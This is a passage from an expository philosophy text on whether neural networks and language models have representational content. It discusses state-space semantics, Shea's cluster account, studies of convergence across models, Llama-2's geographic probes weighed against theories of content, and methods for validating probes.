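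These results answer part of the objection by showing that networks with different numbers of units can be compared and can turn out alike. They are weaker evidence about creatures with different senses. The first three encodings are versions of the same measurements, and the distances between inputs were already correlated at nearly 1 between two of them and at about 0.6 between each of those and the third. Only the sequential encoding was very different, and in the second experiment its networks had a correlation of about 0.3 with those that used light readings. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this low correlation to shorter training.

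The shared task also explains some of the agreement. Suppose each network put all the samples of one colour at a single point and kept the five points equally far apart, which is possible with four hidden units. Every pair of networks would then have a correlation of 1 because they had all learned the same five labels. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* argues that the experiments can't help with Fodor and Lepore's original worry, which was about people with different histories and beliefs, because Laakso and Cottrell's networks had all seen the same samples.

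Churchland nevertheless adopted the method in 1998 as a measure of similarity in meaning. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had confused two kinds of space. An axis of a neural space represents how active a neuron is, whereas an axis of a semantic space represents something a person believes about things. They imagine two people who place rocks at the same point for hardness, colour and weight. One of them also has an axis for animacy and thinks that rocks are more animate than turtles. The smaller space fits inside the larger one, but the two people hardly share a concept of rocks.

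Fodor and Lepore also argue that, if a layer's dimensions have meanings at all, a layer with an extra unit must have an extra semantic dimension. Shea (2003) replies in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* that this assumes every unit stands for a property. Networks A and B support Shea's reply, since B has one more unit but separates the same colours in the same way. Fodor and Lepore's broader objection still holds, however. Two networks can have the same neural geometry but differ in what their states mean.

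### The same shape with another meaning

Nothing about the triangle in the table ties it to colours. It is also an accurate map of a village, a farm 3 km to the east and a church 6 km to the north. Laakso and Cottrell could match the point for red in one network with the point for red in the other only because they knew that the same sample had produced both. They had to use what had caused each point to identify what it stood for, because the geometry showed only how the points were arranged.

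Even within one domain, distances between states can't always fix what each state means, because the arrangement may be symmetrical. Suppose a network represents north, east, south and west as the corners of a square. If the states for east and west trade places, all six distances stay the same. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case of this kind, in which people put on prism glasses that flip the image entering their eyes. At first they reach left for things on their right. Baker and colleagues point out that correlation can't explain this error, and distances can't explain it either. Comparing the person's visual states before and after by Laakso and Cottrell's method would give a correlation of 1, though the person now gets left and right wrong every time. The state is wrong because it sends the hand to the wrong side.

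Most domains are less symmetrical than a square. The sides of the colour triangle are all different, so it fits onto itself in only one way, and an irregular arrangement of thousands of points is even less likely to allow a swap. But the geometry still doesn't account for mistakes. When a network mistakes a horse for a dog on a dark evening, the new point lies among the dog points, as a dog's would.

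In Churchland's 1998 version of the theory, a point gets its content both from its position relative to other contentful points and from its causal relations to stable features of the environment. This again raises Fodor and Lepore's earlier question of what position contributes to content if causal relations connect the points to the world.

### Regions as symbols

Shea argues that position in activation space identifies the vehicles of content. Training tends to gather a hidden layer's activation vectors into clusters, and Shea proposes that these clusters carry content, rather than single units or exact patterns. Shea compares them to the states of a digital computer, where any voltage from 0 to 1.4, for example, counts as a 0 and any higher voltage counts as a 1. Similarly, slightly different patterns in the same cluster are tokens of the same type.

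This gives a distributed system discrete tokens without giving any single unit a meaning. Fodor often asked what connectionists' representations are distributed *over*. He said that if the answer is neurons, connectionism is only about hardware, and if it is other representations, connectionism is the old idea of building complex concepts from simple ones. Shea, in *Representational Development Need Not Be Explicable-By-Content*, replies that representations can be distributed over units that carry information but represent nothing. In the 96-digit colour encoding, for example, a single digit makes sense only as part of an eight-digit number.

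Shea argues that the clusters have content because trained networks often classify new inputs correctly. These inputs produce new activation patterns, but the patterns fall into existing clusters. This would be a remarkable coincidence unless the new inputs shared some property with the old ones in the same cluster. Shea therefore assigns to each cluster the property that its training samples share, that distinguishes them from the samples in other clusters, and that is relevant to the network's task. NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to pronounce English text, had outputs for individual speech sounds, but its hidden layer also separated vowels from consonants. On Shea's account, one of its clusters meant, roughly, "this is a vowel". If a consonant put the layer into that cluster, the network misrepresented it as a vowel, and usually gave a wrong output as well.

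A story about tanks, possibly apocryphal, shows why the task isn't enough to fix the content. A network learned to tell photographs of camouflaged tanks from photographs without tanks, then failed completely on a new batch. The original tank pictures were all taken in the morning and the others in the afternoon, and the network had learned to detect the light. Shea says it had become sensitive to the wrong property. This natural verdict doesn't obviously follow from Shea's rule, because the training samples in the tank cluster had both a tank and morning light. To choose between these two contents, we need to know what the network would do with a tank photographed in the afternoon.

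Shea also concedes that the clusters get their content from the network's outputs, and that the researcher who trained the network decided what those outputs mean. Without a researcher, something else has to fix the content of the outputs, and the candidates include natural selection and a history of causal contact.

Shea's argument also does not quite show that clusters are the causally important units, because an actual network has particular weights. Nearby points produce similar inputs to the next layer whatever the weights, and only nearness guarantees this. But with particular weights, distant points can also produce the same input. In the chimpanzee table, gorilla (1, 0, 1, 0) and ladder (0, 1, 0, 1) are as far apart as two patterns can be, yet both give the chimpanzee detector an input of exactly 0. Two points that are very close can also have opposite effects if they lie on either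 side of a threshold. Whether a region counts as one symbol should therefore depend on whether the later layers respond to its points in the same way, not on whether the points look like a cluster.

With that amendment, the proposal can explain sameness of meaning, which state-space semantics could not. Fodor and Lepore had argued that similarity of meaning can't replace sameness of meaning in explanations of behaviour. For example, imitation diamonds are similar to diamonds, but someone who wants a diamond has no reason to enter a shop that they believe sells only imitations. If clusters are the vehicles, two states in one cluster have the same content. Two networks can also have clusters with the same contents in different arrangements. Shea therefore holds that if two networks form clusters and learned the same task from the same samples, a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test is sufficient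 for shared content but not necessary.

The resulting representations are simple because each cluster represents a whole claim about the current input, with no separate parts for *this* and *vowel*. A network of this kind therefore resembles the traffic-light creature, and Shea doesn't claim that it has concepts. It also represents only one input at a time. A language model's vector represents many items at once, so researchers who study such models usually look for directions in the space instead of regions.

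### Do separately trained models agree?

Comparing distances has since become a standard tool. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) brought it to neuroscience, where researchers face the same problem when matching a model's units to the channels of a brain recording. Machine-learning researchers now apply similar measures to systems that differ from one another much more than Laakso and Cottrell's networks did.

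In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from images and another from text. To test this, they found a picture's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model, then counted how many neighbours the two lists shared. They repeated this for many captioned pictures. The overlap grew as the language models got better, but it reached only about 0.16 out of 1, or between one and two neighbours in ten. They left open whether that counts as a large overlap.

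Text models have more similar representations. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Rishi Jha and colleagues translated one text model's vectors into another's without any examples of matching vectors. The best translations had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the correct vectors, where 1 means the same direction. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) applies the same idea to brain recordings from different people.

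If the representations of dogs and horses could trade places without changing the geometry, a method that uses only geometry could not tell which was which. Large, irregular domains are less likely to allow such swaps, so shape may be enough to match one system's states with another's. But the match doesn't fix what either system is about, just as matching two street maps of Paris by their shapes isn't what makes them maps of Paris.

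*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) called the evidence for convergence overwhelming, while noting that researchers disagree about what the models are converging to. But *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that some similarity scores rise merely because networks get wider or deeper. When it corrected for this by comparing each score with scores for shuffled items, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Vision and language models still matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours were. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that such comparisons change both the scale (local or global) and what is compared (relations or distances) at once. It tests relations and distances at each scale, and also concludes that models share relations more than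 distances.

Two networks with a high similarity score may still differ in content. A network that detects tanks and one that detects morning light would sort the original photographs into the same two groups, so any measure based on those photographs would give them a high score. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn of similar mistakes in comparisons between artificial networks and primate brains, where researchers infer a shared mechanism from similar geometry. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026), which proposes a measure for single images, also points out that the scores are usually averages over many items. Two models could agree well on average and still differ in how they represent a particular item, such as chimpanzees.

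If models share neighbours but not distances, this is a bigger problem for Churchland's theory than for Shea's. On Churchland's theory, a state's content depends on its distances from all the other states, so if two models had different distances, the content of every state would differ at least somewhat between them. Shea's theory requires only that the same inputs fall into the same groups, however far apart the groups are. But shared neighbours don't guarantee groups. Two networks could both arrange a thousand shades evenly from red to yellow, with each shade having the same neighbours in both, without either network having a region that ends where orange does.

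## Are a language model's states about the world or about text?

When the language model Llama-2 processes the word "Paris", a simple formula can estimate the city's location from the model's activation vector. The pattern of activity could be about the city, the word "Paris", or which other words tend to appear near that word. These usually vary together, so it is hard to tell which one the pattern represents.

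Naturalistic theories of content try to answer such questions using only causes, probabilities, histories of selection and the like, without assuming that anything already has a meaning. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that language models satisfy key conditions of each of the main theories. Other philosophers start from the same theories and conclude that the models represent only text, or only what people believe. The location of a city is a good test case because researchers have studied it closely and it is plainly not a fact about words.

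### Places and dates in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2 and recorded the activation vector at the end of each name. They fitted a linear probe, which predicts latitude and longitude as weighted sums of the vector's entries, and tested it on places left out of the fitting. They scored the predictions by R², the share of variation in the true coordinates that they explained. A perfect probe scores 1, and always guessing the average location scores 0. For the largest version of Llama-2, the probe scored 0.91. A similar probe for the year in which a historical figure died scored 0.84, but for places within New York City the score was only 0.36.

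Gurnee and Tegmark considered the possibility that the model has only a separate feature for each country, such as *in France* or *in Peru*. The probe could then learn to answer 46 degrees north for the first and 9 degrees south for the second, and the map would be in the probe rather than the model. To test this, they fitted probes with a whole country missing from the training data. They measured error as the share of places that the probe put closer to a place's true location than it put that place itself, which is 0.5 for random guesses. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was missing. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model itself has learned something like a map.

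At least some of this does not require a language model. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) repeated the analysis without running the name through a neural network. It used static word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of about 0.5 to 0.6. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which can distinguish places with the same name, reached 0.79, about the same as a small language model. Some of the clues were mundane, such as the names of eastern places having vectors closer to British spellings like "organising", and those of western places having vectors closer to the names of American universities.

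Barenholtz also found that guessing the average location for a place's country gives an R² of at least 0.96, higher than Llama-2's, so a high R² is poor evidence of a map. But Llama-2's activations do carry finer geographic information than country membership. Half of the predictions made from them fell within about 760 km of the true location, compared with 2,450 km for the Wikipedia vectors. When Barenholtz removed everything that country membership could predict from the activations, a new probe could still put the places within a country in rough order, with a correlation of 0.55 from south to north and 0.53 from west to east. Also removing what the word vectors could predict lowered these correlations only to 0.46 and 0.39. Features for regions and provinces might explain the remaining correlations.

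When a whole continent was left out of the probe's training data, every method did worse than guessing the average. This failure is less serious than it sounds, because a probe trained without any places in the Americas has little data on how the model represents longitudes such as 100 degrees west. The comparison also included no model larger than the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2, which is very small by 2026 standards.

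### What causes the state

According to informational theories, a state represents something partly by carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. The philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, it is certain to be so. Others require only that the state make it more likely. Goldstein and Levinstein think successful probes show that language models meet this kind of condition.

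Paris's location is fixed, so no state can reduce uncertainty about it. The pattern is informative only across many names. A text might mention any of thousands of places, and the activation vector narrows down where the mentioned place is. It also narrows down which word the text contains and which words are likely to be nearby. Because the pattern carries information about the city, the word and the statistics, we can't use information to determine which of the three it represents.

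It also can't explain mistakes, because of the disjunction problem. If a story mentions Paris, Texas, and the model's pattern is the one for the French capital, we want to say that the model has the wrong place, not that the pattern means *Paris, France or Paris, Texas*. Places often share names. Gurnee and Tegmark, for example, had to deal with 31 American counties called Washington.

Fodor proposed to solve the problem by comparing the causes. Zebras and cleverly painted mules both cause thoughts of zebras, but the mules do so only because zebras do. Zebras would still cause the thought if nobody ever painted a mule. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence and concluded that the thought means *zebra*. The theory handles the two Parises well. The Texan town triggers the French pattern only because the model has learned to produce that pattern for the French city, so the pattern means the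 French city and is wrong when the town triggers it.

Fodor's test also seems to count against the view that the pattern means the city. Paris can affect the pattern only through words, so if the word "Paris" stopped producing the pattern, the city would stop producing it too. But if the city vanished, the word would still produce the pattern. The city's link to the pattern depends on the word's link and not the other way round, so by this test the pattern means the word.

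Human perception faces the same difficulty, since a cat affects your thoughts only through patterns of light on your retina. A common answer is that endlessly many patterns of light can prompt thoughts of a cat, and the cat is what they have in common. Something similar may be true of language models. Goldstein and Levinstein cite research on the model Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the same internal features responded to a concept in English, French and Chinese. A state that responds to a city's name in several languages isn't tracking any one word. This is weaker evidence against the view that the state tracks statistical patterns in text, because the names for Paris in different languages appear near similar sets of words (those for France, the Seine and the Louvre). The state could be tracking that shared pattern of use.

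Goldstein and Levinstein defend the view that a model's states can represent a city itself by arguing that cities cause texts, texts cause the model's states, and causal theories allow such long chains. A thing need not even cause its representation. A barometer's reading represents a coming storm, though the storm doesn't cause the reading, since a fall in air pressure causes both. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, doubts that causal chains through text are tight enough, because people write so much about things that are absent, future or fictional. This is a serious problem for a state that is meant to represent that there is a coconut here. It matters less for the location of a city, since a text can be good evidence of where Paris is wherever it was written.

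### What training selected for

Millière and Buckner (2026) observe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that naturalistic theories usually explain error by appealing to function. A state represents what it has the function of indicating, and it can perform that function badly, as a heart can. Teleosemantic theories derive the function from a history of selection. The chapter *Teleosemantics* uses the example of vervet monkeys, which run into trees when they hear one alarm call and look up when they hear another. The first response is right for a leopard and the second for an eagle, so the calls mean leopard and eagle. How the hearers respond fixes the content of the call. A monkey that gives the leopard call when there is no leopard has therefore made a mistake, however often this happens.

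The standard difficulty is that the same history of selection fits several descriptions. Toads snap at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies, and flies are food. The philosopher Karen Neander holds that the toad's perceptual state represents something small, dark and moving. On Shea's more recent account, the snapping is aimed at flies or at food, because catching those kept the habit going.

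Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training counts as selection. Natural selection works on random mutations, whereas training changes the weights in whatever direction reduces error, but they consider this difference irrelevant because both processes determine what counts as success. Their argument seems right, but it shows only that training can give a model's states functions, without establishing which functions they have.

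Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, a stage called pre-training. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and few people hear about it. A model that completes "The capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw" is then wrong about Poland, but it has succeeded if its only task is to predict how people finish the sentence. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning paper, examines what teleosemantics requires of a history of selection and concludes that the activation vectors and features of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics, which are facts about which words appear together.

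A language model's training objective alone doesn't establish that its states are about text. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that because models learn only to predict words, any implicit beliefs they have must be about correlations between words. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy. Natural selection favors whatever helps an animal leave descendants, yet a heart has the function of pumping blood. Similarly, a pattern in a model could have the function of tracking a city's location because this helps the model predict text. Williams imagines a model continuing the words of someone who is bad at geography. To predict that person's answer, the model might start from the correct capital and then change it to a wrong one.

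There is some evidence that location is useful to models in this way. Gurnee and Tegmark switched off single units in Llama-2 that responded to the locations of places. For one unit, the predictions that worsened most were nearly all in descriptions of climate, such as whether a town has a tropical monsoon climate. A town's location affects what people write about its weather, so a model that tracks location can predict what they write.

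But a city's location helps a model predict text only to the extent that texts reflect it. Rome lies slightly north of New York. If most people believed the opposite and wrote accordingly, pre-training would reward a state that placed Rome south of New York. By contrast, a toad that snapped at falling leaves would go hungry no matter how many other toads did the same. The conference paper therefore has a strong case that pre-training ties a model's states to text, although "co-occurrence statistics" may describe the tie too narrowly if the model uses a location to predict the words.

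After pre-training, developers usually fine-tune a model, partly on human ratings of its answers. Williams argues that this changes the model's task, because raters mark answers down for being false, whereas pre-training does not penalize falsehood as such. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière take a similar view in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), arguing that at least some language models meet the conditions for referring to things in the world. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* disagrees about what the ratings select for, and concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations toward human beliefs, as expressed in texts and ratings. Raters who shared the mistake about Rome would reward it. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) makes the related complaint that a model selected for adequate language only borrows the raters' connection to the world.

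One objection is that this argument seems to apply to schoolchildren too. A geography teacher marks answers according to the teacher's own beliefs, so pupils learn the teacher's errors. Yet nobody concludes that the pupils' thoughts about Rome are about the teacher's beliefs. A defender of the argument can reply that children have thoughts about places before they go to school, because they have lived in some. Cojocariu holds that language coordinates with a connection to the environment that simple creatures have without language. The disagreement is then about whether a system can get its *first* states about the world through others' judgments. Cojocariu points out that teleosemantics offers little guidance here, because its credibility comes from its application to creatures without language, which selection shaped for tasks such as feeding and fleeing.

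Some rewards don't depend on what anyone believes. For example, developers can train a model on programming tasks and reward it only if its code works when run. That may give some of the model's states the function of tracking how programs behave, but not the function of tracking facts about Rome.

The evidence also does not fit well with the more optimistic view. Gurnee and Tegmark used the base versions of Llama-2, which had not been fine-tuned on human ratings. If fine-tuning is what makes a model's states about the world, then the best-known location patterns belong to models that never had it. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that this matters less than one might expect, because a system can have some competence relevant to the world, at least in the case of understanding, without having states directed at the world.

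### A map that something reads

On structural theories, mental representations are like maps. A set of states represents a set of things partly because the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things. Such mirroring is easy to find, as the colour triangle that also served as a map of a village showed, so Williams requires that the system *exploit* it. The relations among the states must make a difference to later processing, and the system's success must depend on how well they match the relations in the world. The classic example is the place cells in a rat's brain. Each is most active when the rat is in a particular spot, and cells for neighbouring spots excite one another. According to several models of route planning, the rat uses these links to find a short way to its goal. If those models are right, the links represent space because the rat's success depends on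 how well they match its surroundings.

Language models have a second structure to mirror. If the statistics of text themselves mirror the layout of the world, then a model that mirrors the statistics will match the world as a side effect. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, show how this can happen. They start from a standard measure of how much more often two words appear together than chance would predict:

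log(P_ij / (P_i × P_j))

Here P_ij is the probability that words *i* and *j* appear near each other, and P_i and P_j are their individual probabilities. Simple word-vector methods choose vectors so that the dot product of two words' vectors (the sum of the products of their matching elements) is close to this score.

Suppose the score is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), for winter, spring, summer and autumn, have exactly these dot products, and any other vectors with the same dot products also form a square. The vectors therefore place the seasons in a loop, in the order of the year, although the method only counts words. Karkada and colleagues prove general versions of this result for word vectors, covering cases where the score depends only on the distance between two times or places. They find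 that the predicted shapes match those inside large language models.

One of their results favors the other side. They removed every sentence in which two months appear together, and the months still formed a loop in vectors of moderate size. They attribute this to the time of year affecting many other words as well, so that how often each month occurs with those words is enough to fix its position in the loop. The statistics reflect the yearly cycle because many of the things people write about follow the seasons. A model that captures the statistics has therefore captured something real, but we can't tell from this whether its success depends on matching the seasons or matching the words.

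We first need to know which relations inside the model affect its processing. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a language model has several kinds of representational vehicle. A direction in activation space can carry content, and so can the distance between two vectors, but only if some operation uses that distance. Attention heads compare pairs of vectors directly to determine how much each word's vector draws on the vectors of other words. Older recurrent networks compress everything they have read into one vector and, on Mallory's account, have no operation that makes such comparisons. Other vehicles, such as some of the input codes for words, share no structure with what they represent.

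Experiments show that models use some of these relations. Williams describes work by Jack Merullo and colleagues on how models name capital cities. At certain layers, a model adds a vector that takes it from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector while the model processed another country tended to produce that country's capital, or at least raise its rank among the possible next words, but it had no effect in 37% of cases.

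The most relevant experiment on locations is by Yida Chen and colleagues in 2023, also reported by Williams. They used probes to find latitude and longitude in two smaller language models, then changed the activation vectors. Pushing the vectors away from a city's correct position made the models much worse at identifying which country the city was in, while pushing them toward it improved the answers slightly. Millière and Buckner recommend a similar test for misrepresentation. If a state has the wrong value when a model makes a mistake, and correcting the state corrects the mistake, then a false representation probably caused the mistake. But the test assumes we already know what the state represents, and a state that is wrong about the city may be an accurate record of misleading text.

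Williams objects that the models had only been pre-trained, so their success should be measured by how well they predict text, not by whether they name the right country. Williams also points out that Chen and colleagues changed only the match with geography and didn't compare it with the match to word statistics. Moreover, naming a country requires only a country label, so the result doesn't show that the models use the *relations* between places. A better test would be to change the model's representation of one city's location and then ask whether that city is farther north than another.

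Williams proposes a way to test whether a language model's states are about the world or about text. "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with "Abuja". An experimenter could adjust the geometry of a layer to fit either the true capitals or the common pairings, and see which adjustment improves the model's performance more. Performance would mean how well a pre-trained model predicts text, or how often a model fine-tuned on human ratings gives true answers.

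Yetman would reject the demand for success. Someone who always lines up a map the wrong way round will reliably get lost but is still using a map, so Yetman's conditions require robust behaviour, not success. This is plausible for a printed map, because the mapmaker has already settled what it is a map of. Nobody has settled what a language model's states represent, and Williams relies on success to decide whether they represent the city or the statistics. Yetman explicitly leaves open whether the contents are features of text or of the world.

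### What follows from "Paris"

According to functional-role theories, a state's meaning depends on what leads to it in thinking and what it leads to. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models have meanings of this kind. Millière and Buckner report that Piantadosi and Hill point to concepts such as *justice* and *perpetual motion machine*, which are meaningful although they don't clearly refer to anything in the world. Such concepts get their meaning from their relations to other concepts, and text is a rich record of those relations. On this view, a pattern means *Paris* if it leads to the right conclusions, for example that the city is in France and north of Lyon.

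The best-known difficulty is holism. If every connection between concepts contributes to meaning, then learning about one new café changes the meaning of *Paris* and of every concept connected to it. It is also hard to see how relations among states could determine what would make any of them true. The standard version of the theory, by the philosopher Ned Block, includes links to perception and action among the relations that matter, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) doubts that the theory applies to such models, because the theory assumes that thinkers already have nonlinguistic representations of things outside them, but it accepts that models can still develop internal states that track aspects of the world.

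Role alone also can't distinguish a real place from an invented one. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a study by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh, which found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial layout of Middle-earth. A model could reason about the journey from the Shire to Mordor just as it reasons about the journey from Paris to Lyon. On this theory, both sets of states would be meaningful and organized like a map. But only Paris and Lyon are real places, which could turn out to be somewhere other than where the model's states put them. The relevant difference seems to be that Paris played some part in causing the texts about it, so the role theorist needs a causal link after all.

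### Does a model need senses?

Many critics think that a causal link through text can't be enough to make a language model's states about the world. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with a superintelligent octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the islanders' messages so well that it can impersonate one of them, but it has never seen a coconut, and Bender and Koller think it can't connect the word to the thing. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that a model learns only the patterns in people's descriptions of the world, not the patterns in the world that people are describing.

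Goldstein and Levinstein have no strong judgment about what the octopus can represent, but they argue that a sufficiently capable reader could form hypotheses about what produced a text, as scientists do about things too small to see. They cite an experiment by Adam Shai and colleagues, who trained networks on sequences of symbols generated by a process with hidden states. The networks' activations came to encode how probable each hidden state was, given the symbols so far. A network can therefore represent something that never appears in its input. A critic can reply that those hidden states belonged to a mathematical process for generating symbols, so representing them is still representing the source of a text. But Goldstein and Levinstein describe Paris in roughly the same way, as one of the sources of texts about Paris.

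People also refer to many things they have never encountered. On a view that goes back to Saul Kripke, you can refer to an ancient city because your use of its name descends, through a chain of other speakers, from people who knew the city. Millière and Buckner discuss several philosophers who extend this view to the words that language models produce. It is less clear that the view extends to the models' internal states, because words can refer even when the thing that carries them has no such states. The word "Paris" in a printed train timetable refers to Paris, although the timetable has no states that represent anything to it.

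Goldstein and Levinstein add that the objection from the senses is fragile, since many current models take images as well as text. On a teleosemantic view, adding images makes less difference. Millière and Buckner note that if what matters is the right history of selection, senses and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient. A photograph of the Eiffel Tower would give a model a more direct causal link to Paris, but the model would still learn from text that Paris is at 49 degrees north, as most people do.

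## Does a successful probe show that a network represents something?

The evidence that Llama-2 has something like a map of the world came mostly from probes. A probe is also a model, so its success might be due more to the probe than to the network. Researchers have tested for this in several ways, using a small network trained only on the moves of a board game.

### Training and scoring a probe

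Suppose we want to know whether a language model registers if the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. We run many sentences through the model, record the activation vector *h* at a fixed point and label each vector with the correct answer. A linear probe multiplies each entry of the vector by a weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

p(plural) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

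Training adjusts the probe's weights and leaves the network's alone. It tries to reduce the loss, which is −ln of the probability that the probe gives to the correct label. Here is a probe with weights (1, −1) and *b* = 0, applied to vectors from two units:

| Subject | Vector | w·h + b | p(plural) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The keys to the cabinet | (3, 1) | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| The key to the cabinets | (1, 2) | −1 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
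| The child with the toys | (2, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

The probe gets the first two right and the third wrong, and its average loss is 0.47. If there are more than two labels, the probe has a separate set of weights for each label. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which is to score the probe on examples left out of its training data.

Harding points out in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that a low loss guarantees a minimum of mutual information between the property and the activations, because the uncertainty that remains once we know the activations can't exceed the average loss. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, the initial uncertainty is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. An average loss of 0.47 nats over a large test set would mean that the activations carry at least 0.22 nats of information about whether the subject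 is singular or plural, or about a third of a bit.

### When the probe does the work

A network's activations carry information about almost everything in its input. Processing can't add information about the input, so the text of a sentence contains at least as much information about its subject as any later layer. A sufficiently powerful probe could itself compute the sentence's grammatical structure from the network's first layer.

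In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang tested how much of a probe's success could come from its own ability to memorize. They gave every word an arbitrary tag, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained probes to predict these tags. Since the tags followed no pattern, a probe could succeed only by memorizing them. In one layer of the language model ELMo, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the arbitrary tags with 71.2%. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on parts of speech and 92.8% on the arbitrary tags. The second probe's success on parts of speech was much weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could memorize arbitrary tags almost as accurately.

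The control task shows that we can infer little from a probe's accuracy without a comparison, not that ELMo lacks information about parts of speech. Another comparison is an untrained network with random weights, which still passes on much of its input. *Conditional probing* measures how much a layer adds to what a probe could get from a baseline. *Does My Representation Capture X?* (2021) introduced software for running such checks systematically, because the pitfalls of probing had led to premature and incorrect claims.

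### Erasing a property

Even if a simple probe succeeds, the network may make no use of what the probe finds. Researchers test for this by erasing the information and seeing whether the network's behaviour changes. For a linear probe with *b* = 0, we can replace each vector *h* with

h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

In the table, (3, 1) becomes (2, 2) and (1, 2) becomes (1.5, 1.5). The probe now gives both vectors a probability of 0.5. Other directions might still distinguish singular from plural, so a method called iterative null-space projection trains a new probe on the altered vectors, removes its direction, and repeats this until linear probes do no better than guessing.

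Yanai Elazar and colleagues used this method on the language model BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). BERT could identify the words in its input with about 94% accuracy. Erasing information about broad parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from its last layer lowered accuracy to about 62%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it only to about 90%. Erasing information about where phrases begin, which a probe had found with about 85% accuracy, did not lower BERT's accuracy at all. Both properties were easy to decode, but the model's output depended on only one of them.

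Harding raises two problems with erasure. A non-linear probe can sometimes recover a property after every linear probe has failed, so a network that still works after erasure may be using the information that remains. Erasure can also remove too much, because it deletes whole directions, and the network may encode another property partly along them. BERT's loss of accuracy might then be due to damage to that other property. Comparing the result with the effect of erasing random directions helps only partly, because random directions are less likely to carry anything important.

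Millière and Buckner cite a narrower result from a 2022 study by Karim Lasri and colleagues, *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*. Erasing information about number impaired BERT's ability to make verbs agree with their subjects. This result is more convincing because the damage is of the kind one would predict. The study also found that BERT encodes number differently for nouns and for verbs, so BERT has no single repeatable state that corresponds to what a grammarian would call "plural" in both.

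Probing accuracy is also a poor general test of explanations. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) built ten systems with known correct explanations and paired them with altered versions for which those explanations were wrong. They tested more than thirty measures of an explanation's validity, including probing accuracy. Only measures based on interventions reliably distinguished right explanations from wrong ones, and only if they also checked the parts of the system that the explanation left out.

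### Information, use and error

Harding proposes three conditions for saying that a network's activations represent a property. They must carry information about it, the network must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Each condition has its own test:

| Condition | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Train a probe for the subject's number | It succeeds on new sentences |
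| Use | Make the number uncertain and leave everything else alone | "Is" and "are" become about equally likely |
| Possible misrepresentation | Take a sentence where the model chose the wrong verb form, and correct the number | The model now chooses the right form |

An intervention on a supposed representation of grammatical number has to affect the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. Suppose a model completing "the man with the children" gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If after the intervention it gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its performance may be worse, but it still favors the singular verb just as strongly. The intervention has evidently disturbed something other than number, perhaps tense.

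To check that an intervention leaves "everything else alone", an experimenter can train probes for other properties and see whether their outputs stay roughly the same, though nobody can do this for every property. If two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can change one without the other, Harding accepts that there may be no fact about which of them the activations represent.

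Harding also argues that a single activation vector carries information only relative to a way of decoding it. The vector (3, 1) carries information about whether a subject is singular or plural only because it belongs to a larger pattern, in which plural subjects tend to produce a higher first entry than second. As with the tensor products, a state counts as a token of some type partly because of how later steps respond to it. We don't know in advance how a network's later layers decode its activations, so Harding treats probes as stand-ins for those layers. A probe is a poor stand-in if it memorizes thousands of words or performs calculations that the later layers couldn't.

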